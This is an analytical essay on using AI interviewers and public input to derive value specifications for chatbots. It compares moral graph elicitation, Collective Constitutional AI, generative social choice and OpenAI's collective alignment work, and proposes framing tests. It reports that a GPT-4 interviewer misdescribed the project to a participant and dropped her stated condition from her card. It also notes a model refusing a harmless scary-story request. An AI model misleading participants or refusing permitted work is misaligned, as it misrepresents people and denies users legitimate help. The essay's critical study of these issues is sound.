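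*Financial Times* columnist Sarah O'Connor raises a more practical worry in a 2026 column, also published in *The Irish Times*. She imagines researchers who neither conduct the interviews nor read the answers, and who receive only a "smooth, machine-processed analysis". Something close to this already happens with ordinary chatbot conversations. In a pilot that Anthropic ran with groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation organization METR, each group used an analysis tool to study roughly 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic, none of the outside researchers saw the raw conversations. This was reasonable because users had not written them for strangers to read, but it also kept the researchers from noticing when a category failed to capture what mattered in the conversations.

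People cannot realistically read every transcript in a large study. At ten minutes per transcript, Anthropic's 80,508 interviews would take one person who could read all 70 languages about 13,400 hours, or nearly seven years of full-time work. Dividing the work among many coders introduces the kind of disagreement that Kostina and colleagues found among their experts. In that study, agreement was higher across different prompts for each of the two most consistent models (alphas of about 0.54 and 0.55) than among the six experts (0.389). But consistent coding can still be inaccurate, and these two models overused Security too.

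Machine coding can recover broad patterns well when the categories are clear. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic tool for grouping conversations that reconstructed the known distribution of topics in artificial data with 94 percent accuracy. But topics are easier to code than values, and real interviews have no known correct answer to check the results against. Ashwin and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to read at least some of the transcripts closely to develop good categories. This is feasible even when there are 80,000 transcripts.

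The best argument for machine coding may be that researchers can easily repeat it. A team that has spent a year coding transcripts by hand is unlikely to start again because a critic dislikes one category. With a classifier, Anthropic could code each person's hopes from their first answer and again from their last, and publish how many people moved from the work category to the family category.

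## From many people's words to a shared statement of values

If 19 percent of people say they want more independence at work, a developer still has to decide how a chatbot should reply to a user who asks whether to confront an interfering supervisor. Several projects have therefore tried to turn many people's answers into a value specification that a developer could use to train or instruct a model. One uses an interview run by a language model. The others use votes, free text or rankings, so comparing them with the first makes it easier to see what the interview adds.

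### Moral graph elicitation

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organization, developed the interview-based method with funding from OpenAI. *OpenAI x DFT*, the institute's first account of the trial, called the method "Democratic Fine-Tuning". *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) calls it moral graph elicitation. The researchers recruited 500 people who resembled the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes to finish.

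Participants chose one of three messages that a user might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he spends all his time at the computer and refuses to do his homework. The remaining message asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The process then had five steps:

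1. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.
2. It wrote a values card, a short structured description of one value, which the participant could approve or ask to change.
3. The system merged cards that seemed to describe the same value.
4. Participants judged whether one value was wiser than another in a particular context.
5. An algorithm ranked the values for each context.

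The interviewer tried to find out what people pay attention to when they make a choice that matters to them. If someone answered with a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask for a story from the person's own life or about somebody they admired. The interviews produced a card for 97 percent of participants.

Merging began before participants saw any cards. After the model wrote a card from a conversation, the system looked for an existing card with the same meaning. If it found one, the participant saw that card instead and said how well it represented what they cared about. Some people therefore approved words that the model had written after talking to someone else. Merging reduced the cards to 85 values. When the researchers asked afterwards, 95 percent of participants said the merged card represented them well.

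For the comparisons, GPT-4 picked two related cards and wrote a first-person story about someone who moved from one value to the other. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first card to the second. The finished "moral graph" had 100 arrows, each tied to a context such as "When motivation is an issue".

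The researchers then ranked the cards with PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders developed to rank web pages by their links. In its standard form, the score of card v is

score(v) = (1 − d) / N + d × Σ score(u) / out(u),

where N is the number of cards and d is usually 0.85. The sum covers every card u with an arrow to v, and out(u) is the number of arrows leaving u. A card scores well if it beats cards that also score well. Suppose arrows lead from cards A, B and C to D, and from D to E. D has beaten three cards and E only one, but E wins by 0.38 to 0.34 because it inherits most of D's score. (This follows the usual practice of dividing the score of a card with no outgoing arrows equally among all the cards.)

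Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then following the chain of referrals. They want an insight to be able to win even if few people start with it. As evidence, they looked at 60 conversations in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value was "Informed Autonomy", with 22 percent. As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This is encouraging, but it concerns only one value and about 13 people.

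The drawback is that one arrow can decide the winner. In the example with five cards, nobody compared E with A, B or C. The method assumes that people who find D wiser than A, and E wiser than D, would also find E wiser than A. Klingefjord and colleagues think this assumption holds for at least one step, but say it needs more research.

The arrows also depend on the stories. One published story links "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". The narrator follows strict routines and feels exhausted, then gets talking about astronomy with a friend and happily reads about it for hours. The story could just as easily have been about someone who dropped one hobby after another until she learned to practice every day. A participant could agree that the narrator had become wiser without believing that curiosity is generally better than discipline. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to make each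 change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could measure this effect by showing half the participants each story and the other half a story in the opposite direction.

### What a values card assumes

A card has a title, a short instruction and a list of things to pay attention to. The format comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who treated values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion belongs on a card, because it reflects what she cares about.

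Klingefjord and colleagues chose this format for several reasons. One-word values are vague. In *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, a talk about the project, Klingefjord (2024) pointed out that two people can both value freedom and have entirely different ideas of it. The paper splits "honesty" into three cards. One person attends to doubts about the evidence, another to how the listener might misunderstand, and another to whether the words feel true to herself. Lists like these also make it easier to judge whether a chatbot's reply follows the value. They should also be harder to fake, because someone who has only picked up a slogan will not know what a person living by that value looks out for.

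The format is based on the assumption that valuing something means attending to it when making a choice, which suits some values better than others. The card for the warehouse worker might list "moments when I can finish a task without interruption" and "signs that my supervisor trusts me". Both are plausible, but they describe what she notices. She had said that she wanted other people to leave her alone, which is a demand about how they should behave.

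Prohibitions are even harder to express as a list of things to pay attention to, which matters when the subject is abortion. In one example, Klingefjord and colleagues replace the rule "pro-choice" with a criterion about encouraging the person to make her own choice without imposing an agenda. On the conservative side, they replace obedience to a religious leader with a criterion about finding people with more wisdom and life experience. The liberal rule changes little because it was already about how to treat the person making the decision. A belief that abortion is wrong is about the act itself, and such a list has no obvious place for it.

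Klingefjord and colleagues would probably answer that slogans hide the values that led people to adopt them. Another, more practical defense is that a chatbot used by people on both sides needs guidance on giving advice more than it needs a verdict on abortion. But if the purpose is to provide that guidance, the interview addresses a narrower question than a participant who wants to say that abortion is wrong may realize.

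Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants cards from the scenario they had chosen, mixed with cards from the other two, and asked them to select the ones that it would be wise to apply. Participants selected 38.2 percent of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3 percent of the others. The researchers take this as evidence that values transfer to new situations. But if a card from a conversation about homework or the Capitol riot suits the abortion question as well as one from a conversation about abortion, the cards may contain little that is specific to abortion. The system had picked cards related to each participant's own value, which would also have made the two groups of cards more alike.

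### One answer, from the chat to the graph

Klingefjord and colleagues publish the full conversation with the participant whose answer about abortion was rated most ideological by a model. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and not have the abortion. She explained that life is sacred to God and that the baby feels pain and has a soul, so the abortion would be murder.

The interviewer restated this as valuing life as sacred and following religious teachings, and asked for a personal story. When she quoted the commandment against killing, it said her faith strongly influenced her values and asked what she paid attention to when faith guided her decisions. From then on it asked about her faith, her feelings and her growth, and never returned to the sacredness of life.

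She said she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was in college and more concerned about herself. She had since matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. When the interviewer asked what stood out, she mentioned how others would feel, how scared she had been, and that she had not considered the full outcome of her actions. Later she said the Bible gives guidance for almost any circumstance. The interviewer asked whether consulting it made her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she agreed to both in nearly the same words.

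The model then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", which tells ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

| What she said | What the card contains |
|---|---|
| Life is sacred, and abortion is murder | Nothing about either |
| She thinks of how others would feel | Nothing about other people |
| She had not considered the full outcome of her actions | The consequences of not adhering to religious beliefs |
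| The Bible guides Christians | The user's religious beliefs, whatever they are |
| Nothing about loyalty or blessing | Feelings of loyalty and blessing |

When the interviewer asked the participant whether the card was accurate, she answered "Yes exactly", as long as the user was a Christian. She said that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The interviewer replied that the card was about her personal values and would not guide conversations with all users, but she still said no. The interviewer then told her that the purpose was to understand how ChatGPT should interact with her specifically. She wrote, "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the interviewer thanked her for submitting her value. The published card does not include her condition.

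The interviewer had also misdescribed the project. Klingefjord and colleagues built the graph to shape how a model treats everyone, and describe it as a target for aligning AI with a population's values. She had rejected the card for general use and approved it only for her own conversations, but the graph does not record that limit.

Her card ended up in a religious branch of the graph, where "Faith-anchored personal growth" was the winning value. Under that value, ChatGPT should consider the user's personal relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. She had wanted ChatGPT to tell the girl not to have an abortion. In the interview, this became support for her religion. The card extended that support to any religion, and the graph replaced it with a value that stresses individual conscience.

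Klingefjord and colleagues think this example shows that the method works, because each step made the value less ideological. The result might well be better guidance for a chatbot, which cannot satisfy both this participant and someone who strongly supports abortion rights. But calling it her value is misleading, because the part she cared about most disappeared during the interview, before anyone who disagreed with her had a say.

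In the follow-up survey, 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented, 75.2 percent had gained respect for the other participants, and 70.3 percent had learned something about other people's values. How ideological someone's first answer seemed did not correlate with how well they felt their values expressed what they cared about.

The paper describes another figure, 89 percent, in two ways. In the main text, participants saw their value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 percent agreed that theirs had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, the 89 percent are people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. These are different claims, since people can accept that they lost a vote fairly and still think the other side is wrong. The main text's version is safer to use because it describes the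 question in more detail.

The graph may not resolve a real conflict between two values. The researchers left out unresolved conflicts, which they say happened about 4 percent of the time. They also ignored the one small cycle they found, in which following the arrows leads back to the same card. They suggest such cases may require voting or separate models for different groups. They had not yet trained a model on the graph.

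### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked Americans to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. No interviewer took part. Anthropic trains Claude partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to choose between possible replies. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how the researchers wrote a new constitution from the public's input and trained a model on it.

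They recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and geography, leaving out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. In total they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

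A participant in this process chooses her own words, at least to begin with. If the warehouse worker writes that AI should not interrupt people who are working, nobody asks why that matters or suggests that she means autonomy. But she has read 30 other statements before writing her own. The researchers started the pool with 21 statements of their own to show the first participants what a suitable statement looked like. In trial runs without examples, people were often confused.

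These seed statements seem to have played a larger role than Huang and colleagues think. The researchers consider it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, since mainly the first voters would have seen them. But at least nine of the 21 seeds reappear among the 75 principles of the final constitution, either almost word for word or merged with similar statements, so the researchers supplied some or all of the content for about one principle in eight. Five of the nine came from Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants would probably have proposed some of them anyway, because few people want a chatbot to be threatening or to endorse torture. Still, the seeds may account for some of the roughly 50 percent overlap the researchers found between the two constitutions.

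Staff then reduced the 1,127 statements to 275 by removing duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. Some of these decisions involved judgment. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way of reporting anything. Removing it makes sense for a constitution that can only guide replies, but the statement clearly expresses a value.

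To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis divides participants into groups who vote alike, in this case two. The score of statement s is

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s),

where each P is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees. The cutoff was effectively 0.723, so a statement that was equally popular in both groups needed a little over 85 percent agreement in each. One with 95 percent in one group and 60 percent in the other would score 0.57 and fail.

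*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as a kind of majority rule. That is right in the sense that a small minority could not get a principle adopted alone, but the rule is much stricter than a majority vote, and a group that mostly disagreed could block a statement. This excludes contested values. The constitution left out both a statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. It mentions neither the conflict between these values nor which should take priority, so it doesn't help a chatbot weigh them.

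Some of the final principles are bland, such as choosing the response that is "most acceptable" or that "has the most good qualities". Klingefjord and colleagues criticize the project for finding agreement on arbitrary comments like these. Their examples are a little unfair, because two of them, that AI should not give advice and that it should rectify historical injustices, do not appear in the final constitution.

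The researchers set the cutoff so that the new constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. Three people then merged similar statements by hand, working independently and settling their differences by discussion. They tried to change as little as possible, but merging lost some content. One participant had written that AI should "show concern for all", avoid giving its opinion and stick with facts. This became part of a statement about preferring facts to opinion, which left out the concern for all.

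The last step was to put every statement into the form "Choose the response that..." because the training method compares pairs of replies. "The AI should never provide misinformation" became an instruction to choose the response "least intended to provide misinformation". The original rule is absolute, but the new one only requires the better of two replies. The original also covers mistakes as well as lies, while the word "intended" makes the new one more about motives. Like the values cards, this format has no natural way to express a prohibition.

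Rewording can visibly affect a model's behavior. One principle in the public constitution is to choose the response that is "least scary", though whoever proposed it may have had sinister robots in mind rather than scary fiction. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution refused, while one trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote the story. The two models were otherwise trained identically, so the constitution is the likely cause, although this is only one example.

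The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and performed about as well in language and mathematics. These results show that public input need not make a model worse, but the researchers had no direct way to measure whether the model followed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and test constitutions, likewise notes that no one had yet investigated how closely such models follow a specific principle.

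Klingefjord and colleagues compared their method, moral graph elicitation, with Polis by running two polls of 300 people each, one of them about the abortion message. Participants in moral graph elicitation gave higher ratings on every question related to legitimacy. But the method combines an interview, personalized cards and stories, so the comparison cannot show which part people liked. Fifteen minutes with an attentive interviewer may make people feel represented whatever happens to their answers afterwards.

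### A set of statements with a guarantee

The two projects described so far try to find values that everyone can accept, while generative social choice allows the final text to contain disagreement. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) collected free-text opinions on abortion policy from 100 US residents and used a language model to write five statements to represent them.

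Each statement has to express a complete position. Fish and colleagues considered letting a statement cover only part of people's views, but concluded that this would favor vague, inoffensive statements.

The method also comes with a guarantee called balanced justified representation, a stronger version of the justified representation rule that could govern the choice of quotations in a report. With n people and k statements, the method assigns everyone to one statement, and each statement gets about n/k people. Write uᵢ(α) for how well statement α represents person i, and ω(i) for the statement assigned to that person. The guarantee says that there can be no group S of at least n/k people, possible statement α and level θ such that

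uᵢ(α) ≥ θ and uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every person i in S.

With 100 people and five statements, a group needs at least 20 members for the guarantee to apply. Suppose 20 people would all rate some possible statement at least 4 out of 5. The guarantee then ensures that at least one of them ends up with a statement they would rate 4 or higher. The statement they all like does not have to be listed beforehand, because the guarantee covers every statement that could be written on the subject.

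This protects small groups less than it may seem to, since only one of the 20 has to be satisfied. Larger groups are better protected. If 50 people would all give the same statement a 4, at most 19 of them can end up with a statement they would rate lower, because any 20 would count as an ignored group. At least 31 must therefore get a statement they would rate 4 or higher.

The method adds one statement at a time. To choose five statements for 100 people, it first prompts the model for the statement that 20 of them support most strongly, measured by how much the least enthusiastic of the 20 likes it. It assigns these 20 people to the statement, sets them aside, and repeats the process with the other 80.

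To prove the guarantee, Fish and colleagues assume that the model can perfectly predict how any participant would rate any statement, including ones nobody has seen, and can always find the best possible statement for a given group. They acknowledge that no real model can do this, so they tested how well theirs approximated it.

A successor paper, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), subtitled *The Next Generation*, extends the proof to models that make errors. It also gives each statement a cost and limits the total cost. Call the largest error in a predicted rating β, and let γ, δ and μ describe how close the generated statements come to the best possible ones. The guarantee then holds with an allowance of

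2β + δ for ratings and 1 / (γμ) for group size.

Roughly, the first term is how far a group's rating may fall below the original guarantee, and the second is how many times larger the group must be for the guarantee to cover it. If predicted ratings can be off by one point and the statements are otherwise perfect, a group that could have had a statement it rated 5 is guaranteed only that one member gets a statement they rate at least 3. If γ is 0.8 and μ is 1, a group needs 25 people instead of 20.

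The proof shows how errors affect the result, but researchers still have to find out how large the errors are. An average could hide the fact that a model predicts some people's opinions worse than others', as happened when models coded the interviews with Rohingya refugees. If the model misunderstood what religious conservatives want, the five statements could look fair according to its predictions but fail to represent those people.

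Fish and colleagues tested their statements on 100 new people. They matched each statement to an equal share of the group, and 84 of the 100 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one gave a rating below "well", the midpoint of the scale. This is good evidence that five statements can cover most American opinion on abortion policy. It does not show whether the people who wrote the original opinions would have accepted the model's version.

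Fish and colleagues' method would probably have represented the view of the participant who called abortion murder better than the moral graph did. If a fifth of the sample had shared her view, that would have been grounds for including a statement close to it. However, a chatbot cannot easily follow five incompatible statements at once. The method describes a population's opinions well, but someone must still decide what to do with them.

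### OpenAI's collective alignment work

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. In its post on the February 2025 version, OpenAI mentioned pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, which the company used to propose changes to the Spec.

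For its survey, OpenAI selected requests for which the best reply is a matter of opinion and generated four replies to each. For each of 5 to 20 requests, participants ranked the replies, explained their choices, scored a list of criteria and wrote criteria of their own. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec. They could write their explanations in their native language but had to be able to read English.

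Specific replies are less vague than general principles, since people can see what they are approving. But asking people to rank replies and explain their rankings is something like asking a closed question with a free-text follow-up. A participant ranking four replies to a political question might have no place except her explanation to say that a chatbot should stay out of politics, and she would have to think of writing it there.

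OpenAI compared people's rankings with the Model Spec by having a reasoning model apply the document to rank the same replies. People agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. This figure probably counts pairs of replies, in which case random rankings would agree about half the time. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

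OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a model proposed changes, and the ranking model tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read people's responses and wrote the proposals, and a model judged whether the participants' explanations supported them. For instance, the researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed.

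The automated method is partly circular, because it uses the same ranking model to interpret the rule and to decide whether the rule is an improvement. A wording that happens to move this model's rankings closer to the public's might not mean the same thing to another model or to a person. OpenAI acknowledges that the results could change with a different model.

OpenAI's internal reviewers had the final say. They adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected some on grounds of principle or feasibility. They also considered risks that individual participants had no reason to think about, such as large-scale personalized political messaging. A company responsible for the consequences has good reasons to keep the final decision, but "public input" here therefore means suggestions the company could decline.

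Participants did not see the final proposals, and OpenAI writes that its interpretation "may not perfectly match their intent". It adds that to find out, it would have to go back to people and ask about the change itself and its effects on the model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment to gather public feedback.

### Control over the questions and the final words

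| Project | Who chose the questions | Who wrote the final words | Whether participants could reject them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral graph elicitation | Researchers chose three messages, and GPT-4 chose the follow-ups | GPT-4 wrote the cards and stories | They could ask for changes to a card and vote against a story's conclusion |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Researchers set the task and wrote 21 seed statements | Participants and researchers wrote statements, which staff merged and reworded | They could vote against statements but not the final principles |
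| Generative social choice | Researchers chose abortion policy as the subject | A language model | No, but a new sample rated the statements |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | OpenAI selected the requests and replies | OpenAI staff, partly from a model's drafts | No |

Moral graph elicitation gave people the most control over the text that represented them individually. The conversation about abortion shows the limits of that control, since the participant objected to the card and the interviewer explained her objection away. The card's wording also wasn't all that mattered, because another value was placed above hers in a comparison she could influence only through her judgments of the three stories she happened to read.

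In Collective Constitutional AI, participants had less help in expressing themselves but more influence over what other people voted on. Outsiders can also check the staff's work more easily, because Huang and colleagues published the original statements, the votes and a table of which statements they merged. These records show where "concern for all" disappeared. To trace a change for the moral graph, outsiders have to read a conversation and work out what the interviewer left out.

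Anthropic promised to use its December interviews to build Claude, but the published results contain no rules for participants to accept or reject. If the company writes rules based on the interviews, it will have to decide, as the earlier projects did, whether to ask people again.

That would be easiest for a project that already uses votes. Before training the model, Huang and colleagues could have put the 75 reworded principles back on Polis and compared the votes with those on the original statements. A sharp drop in support for "least scary" or "least intended to provide misinformation" would have shown which changes of wording mattered to people.

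## Testing each stage for framing

Holding another vote on reworded principles would test one step of a project without changing the others. A researcher can test any stage of an interview in the same way, by changing only that stage and comparing the final results.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an interviewer's paraphrases affect what warehouse workers appear to value. She randomly assigns workers to two versions of an interview with the same model, agenda and instructions for probing. In one version the model restates each answer before asking the next question, and in the other it only asks questions. The same coder then gives every worker one main value, without knowing which version they had. These results are invented:

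| Main value | With paraphrases | Without paraphrases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| Pay | 20% | 26% | 6 points |
| Time with family | 30% | 36% | 6 points |

The effect of the paraphrases is the distance between the two distributions, meaning the two sets of percentages. A common measure is total variation distance. If pᵢ is the share of people in category i in one version and qᵢ is the share in the other, it is

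TV = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

In the example, the distance is ½ × (0.12 + 0.06 + 0.06) = 0.12, so at least 12 percent of workers would have to change category to turn one column into the other. The formula halves the sum because the sum counts each move twice, once in the category the worker leaves and once in the category they join. A distance of 0 means the two versions gave the same percentages, and 1 means they had no category in common.

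The true number could be higher because opposite changes cancel out. If paraphrasing moved 15 of every hundred workers from pay to independence and another 15 from independence to pay, the distance would be 0 even though paraphrasing had affected 30 of every hundred.

Chance also produces some distance, since two random groups rarely give exactly the same percentages. With shares like those in the table and no real effect, the average distance would be about 0.17 with 20 people per version, 0.06 with 200 and 0.02 with 2,000. A distance of 0.12 could therefore easily be due to chance with 20 people per version, but would be hard to attribute to chance with 2,000. The researcher can estimate the chance level for her own data by shuffling the version labels many times and recalculating the distance each time.

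The formula requires each person to be in exactly one category. When people can have several labels, as with the concerns in Anthropic's December study, the researcher has to compare each category separately or treat every combination of labels as its own category. She should also count people who gave no answer. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 41 students to an AI or a human interviewer, and only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions. If people skip because a question is uncomfortable, leaving them out could hide an effect or create a false one.

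### What to vary at each stage

| Stage | What to change | New respondents needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | The order or wording of the main questions | Yes |
| Probes | The interviewing model or its probing instructions | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Whether the interviewer restates and praises answers | Yes |
| Coding | The coding model, its instructions or the human coders | No |
| Aggregation | The rules for counting answers and choosing quotations | No |

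The first three tests need new people because a transcript has no answers to questions nobody asked. If the model asked the worker about her supervisor, researchers can't tell from the transcript what she would have said about the early shift. Interviewing her again wouldn't solve this, because the first interview may have changed her views or reminded her of things. Coding happens after the interview, so researchers can code the same transcript repeatedly without affecting what she said.

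Researchers can test whether the interviewer's paraphrases influenced the coder by deleting the interviewer's messages from existing transcripts before coding them. The coder might, for example, have picked "independence" because the interviewer kept using the word. Testing whether the paraphrases influenced the worker requires new interviews without them.

It would have been technically easy to test the agenda by asking a random subset of Anthropic's December participants about their concerns first. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, describes one that can randomize the order of questions and answer options. The platform built by Gårdhus and colleagues can do the random assignment. It can also be set to ask the main questions word for word, so that a test of the probes doesn't also become a test of the agenda.

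Stages can also interact. Paraphrases may have little effect when the coder reads only the respondent's words but a large effect when the coder reads the whole conversation, so the separate effects may not add up to the total. To check, a researcher could test each of two agendas with each of two interviewers, which takes four groups of respondents. Coding every transcript in two ways would then give eight sets of results without more interviews.

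### Comparisons between interviewers

The most useful test of the probes would be to randomly assign people to models from different companies, give each model the same agenda and instructions, and compare what the people appear to value. None of the studies discussed so far did this. Several came close, but they changed other things besides the model or measured something other than what people appeared to value.

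*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of interviewer designs. It tested five existing systems, including SparkMe, MimiTalk and the interviewer developed by Wuttke and colleagues. Each system interviewed 30 people on each of three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and generative AI at work. In total, there were 450 participants in 15 studies. All five systems ran on GPT-5.4 mini and used the same guide for each topic, so differences between them came mainly from their instructions and how they divided up the work.

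The researchers compared the systems on measures such as how much of the guide people covered, how many leading questions the interviewer asked and how comfortable people felt. They did not report whether the systems led to different conclusions about the participants, such as whether Asian Americans brought up discrimination more often with one interviewer than with another. With only 30 people per interviewer and topic, such a comparison would also be imprecise. In the warehouse worker example, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 0.14 with groups that small.

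Ivey and colleagues partly avoided the need for new respondents by simulating participants. Each simulated participant is a language model with a short biography, settings for six traits, such as talkativeness, and 200 invented memories, six of which concern the interview's topic. When the interviewer asks a question, software finds the five most relevant memories and a model writes an answer. A simulated participant can start again with no trace of an earlier conversation, so the same 30 could talk to all five interviewers.

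Across the 15 studies, the number of leading questions in the simulated interviews had a correlation of 0.98 with the number in the interviews with people. For supportive remarks such as praise and thanks, the correlation rounds to 1. A researcher can therefore learn a good deal from simulated interviews about how leading or flattering an interviewer is before recruiting anyone.

The simulation is limited as a test of how much leading questions change people's answers, because its instructions partly determine the result. Simulated participants with poor memories are told that they often accept a detail presupposed by a question, while very knowledgeable participants are told that they will correct a false premise. A large effect would therefore partly reflect how many participants had each instruction.

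The other comparisons are more limited:

- *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* randomized the kind of probe but used one model.
- Su and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive probes by how well they predicted people's choices.
- Guven and colleagues and Wuttke and colleagues compared an AI with human interviewers, in studies too small to detect anything but very large differences in what people said.

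Su and colleagues also changed interviewer models, but not to compare them. DeepSeek-R1 interviewed the first 20 people in October 2025. By September 2026 the company's online service no longer offered it, so DeepSeek-V4 interviewed the other 26. The two groups came through different channels almost a year apart, so comparing them would not show the effect of changing models.

AInterviewer would suit a test of framing because researchers can choose a model for each agent separately. They could change the model that writes the probes and keep the one that decides when to move on, which would isolate the choice and wording of follow-ups. A third group, whose only follow-up is "Could you tell me more about that?", would be a useful comparison. That question isn't neutral either, but the comparison would show how far each model moved people from what they said with very little prompting.

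Varying the instructions for a single model would also make sense. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* cites research showing that the system prompt can dramatically change an interviewer's behavior and questions. If so, one model given two different prompts could vary more than two companies' models given the same prompt.

### Recoding the same transcripts

Coding tests are easier to run, and researchers have run more of them. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), an earlier study by some of the researchers behind InterviewPlayground, compared two models' ratings with 2,400 human judgments of 100 interview excerpts, on qualities such as how relevant an answer was to the research question. GPT-5.4's average agreement with the typical human rating, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.74, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 0.68. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 two reworded versions of each prompt, its agreement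 fell to 0.71 and 0.67. In this test, rewording the prompts made about as much difference as switching to another company's model.

Older models did worse. In *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (2023), Cuevas and colleagues found low agreement between models and people on the quality and richness of answers.

Two coders can agree equally well with human readers and still make opposite mistakes, with one assigning too many people to independence and the other too many to pay. The published percentages would then depend on which coder the researcher used, so a coding test should report each coder's final percentages as well as the agreement between them.

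Some coders should not know the hypothesis, because a coder who expects to find a theme may read it into vague remarks. This is a particular concern with Anthropic's tool because it uses the interview plan in its analysis. The finding that trust was the main barrier in 79 percent of the interviews with scientists is a good one to test, because outsiders can read all 125 transcripts. A reader who had not seen the company's research goal, which mentions trust, could code them all in about 21 hours, at ten minutes per transcript. If blind readers arrived at 60 percent, the plan might explain the difference, but the readers might also have defined "main barrier" more strictly. Running Anthropic's own classifier with and without the plan would separate these two explanations.

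Su and colleagues used a blind audit and a second coding model, and they required a verbatim quotation for every claim about a transcript. Software checked the quotations against the text and found no invented ones.

### What participants' approval can detect

A simpler check is to ask people whether the interview represented them accurately. In Anthropic's 2025 pilot, 1,212 of the 1,250 professionals rated the conversation at least 5 out of 7 for capturing their thoughts, and nearly half gave it the highest rating for satisfaction.

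Such ratings are good for finding gross errors. When Ivey and colleagues read the transcripts with the lowest ratings, the most common problem was repetition. One participant told the interviewer, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question". Surveys can also reveal problems that the transcript doesn't show. People who were uncomfortable with questions about subjects such as discrimination often didn't tell the interviewer but mentioned it in the survey afterwards.

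But Anthropic's participants rated only the conversation. They did not see which categories Claude had put them in or how the company had summarized their views, so their approval does not apply to the last two stages.

It is also weak evidence about paraphrasing, because a worker who has accepted the interviewer's plausible description of her will judge the conversation partly by that description. The people who approved values cards had a written summary they could object to, yet the card about religion still left out the condition its author had insisted on.

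Topics that never came up are even harder to notice. The worker would have to think of her children while answering a question about the interview to notice that it had missed them. The people Bond and colleagues studied overlooked many of their own objectives even when thinking about a decision that mattered to them, and someone rating a conversation has less reason to search her memory.

A small calculation shows how much the type of error matters. Suppose 20 percent of summaries are wrong, and people approve 95 percent of the accurate ones. If the errors are gross and people approve only 5 percent of the wrong summaries, the share of wrong ones among those they approve is

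(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 1.3%.

If the errors are plausible and people approve 85 percent of the wrong summaries, the share of approved summaries that are wrong is 18 percent, hardly better than before people were asked to approve them.

Researchers could test whether people notice errors in their summaries. They could show each person either an accurate summary or one with a deliberate but plausible change, such as reversing the order of the person's two main values, and disclose any change afterwards. If people approved both kinds about equally often, a high approval rate would be very weak evidence that the summaries were accurate. Asking "What did we leave out?" and showing a list of topics that other people raised would also help identify missing subjects, although the list would introduce its own framing.

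### Publishing prompts and transcripts

Outsiders need different materials to test different stages. They can recode interviews if they have the transcripts and the category definitions. They need the agenda, the prompts and the model to repeat the interviews with new people.

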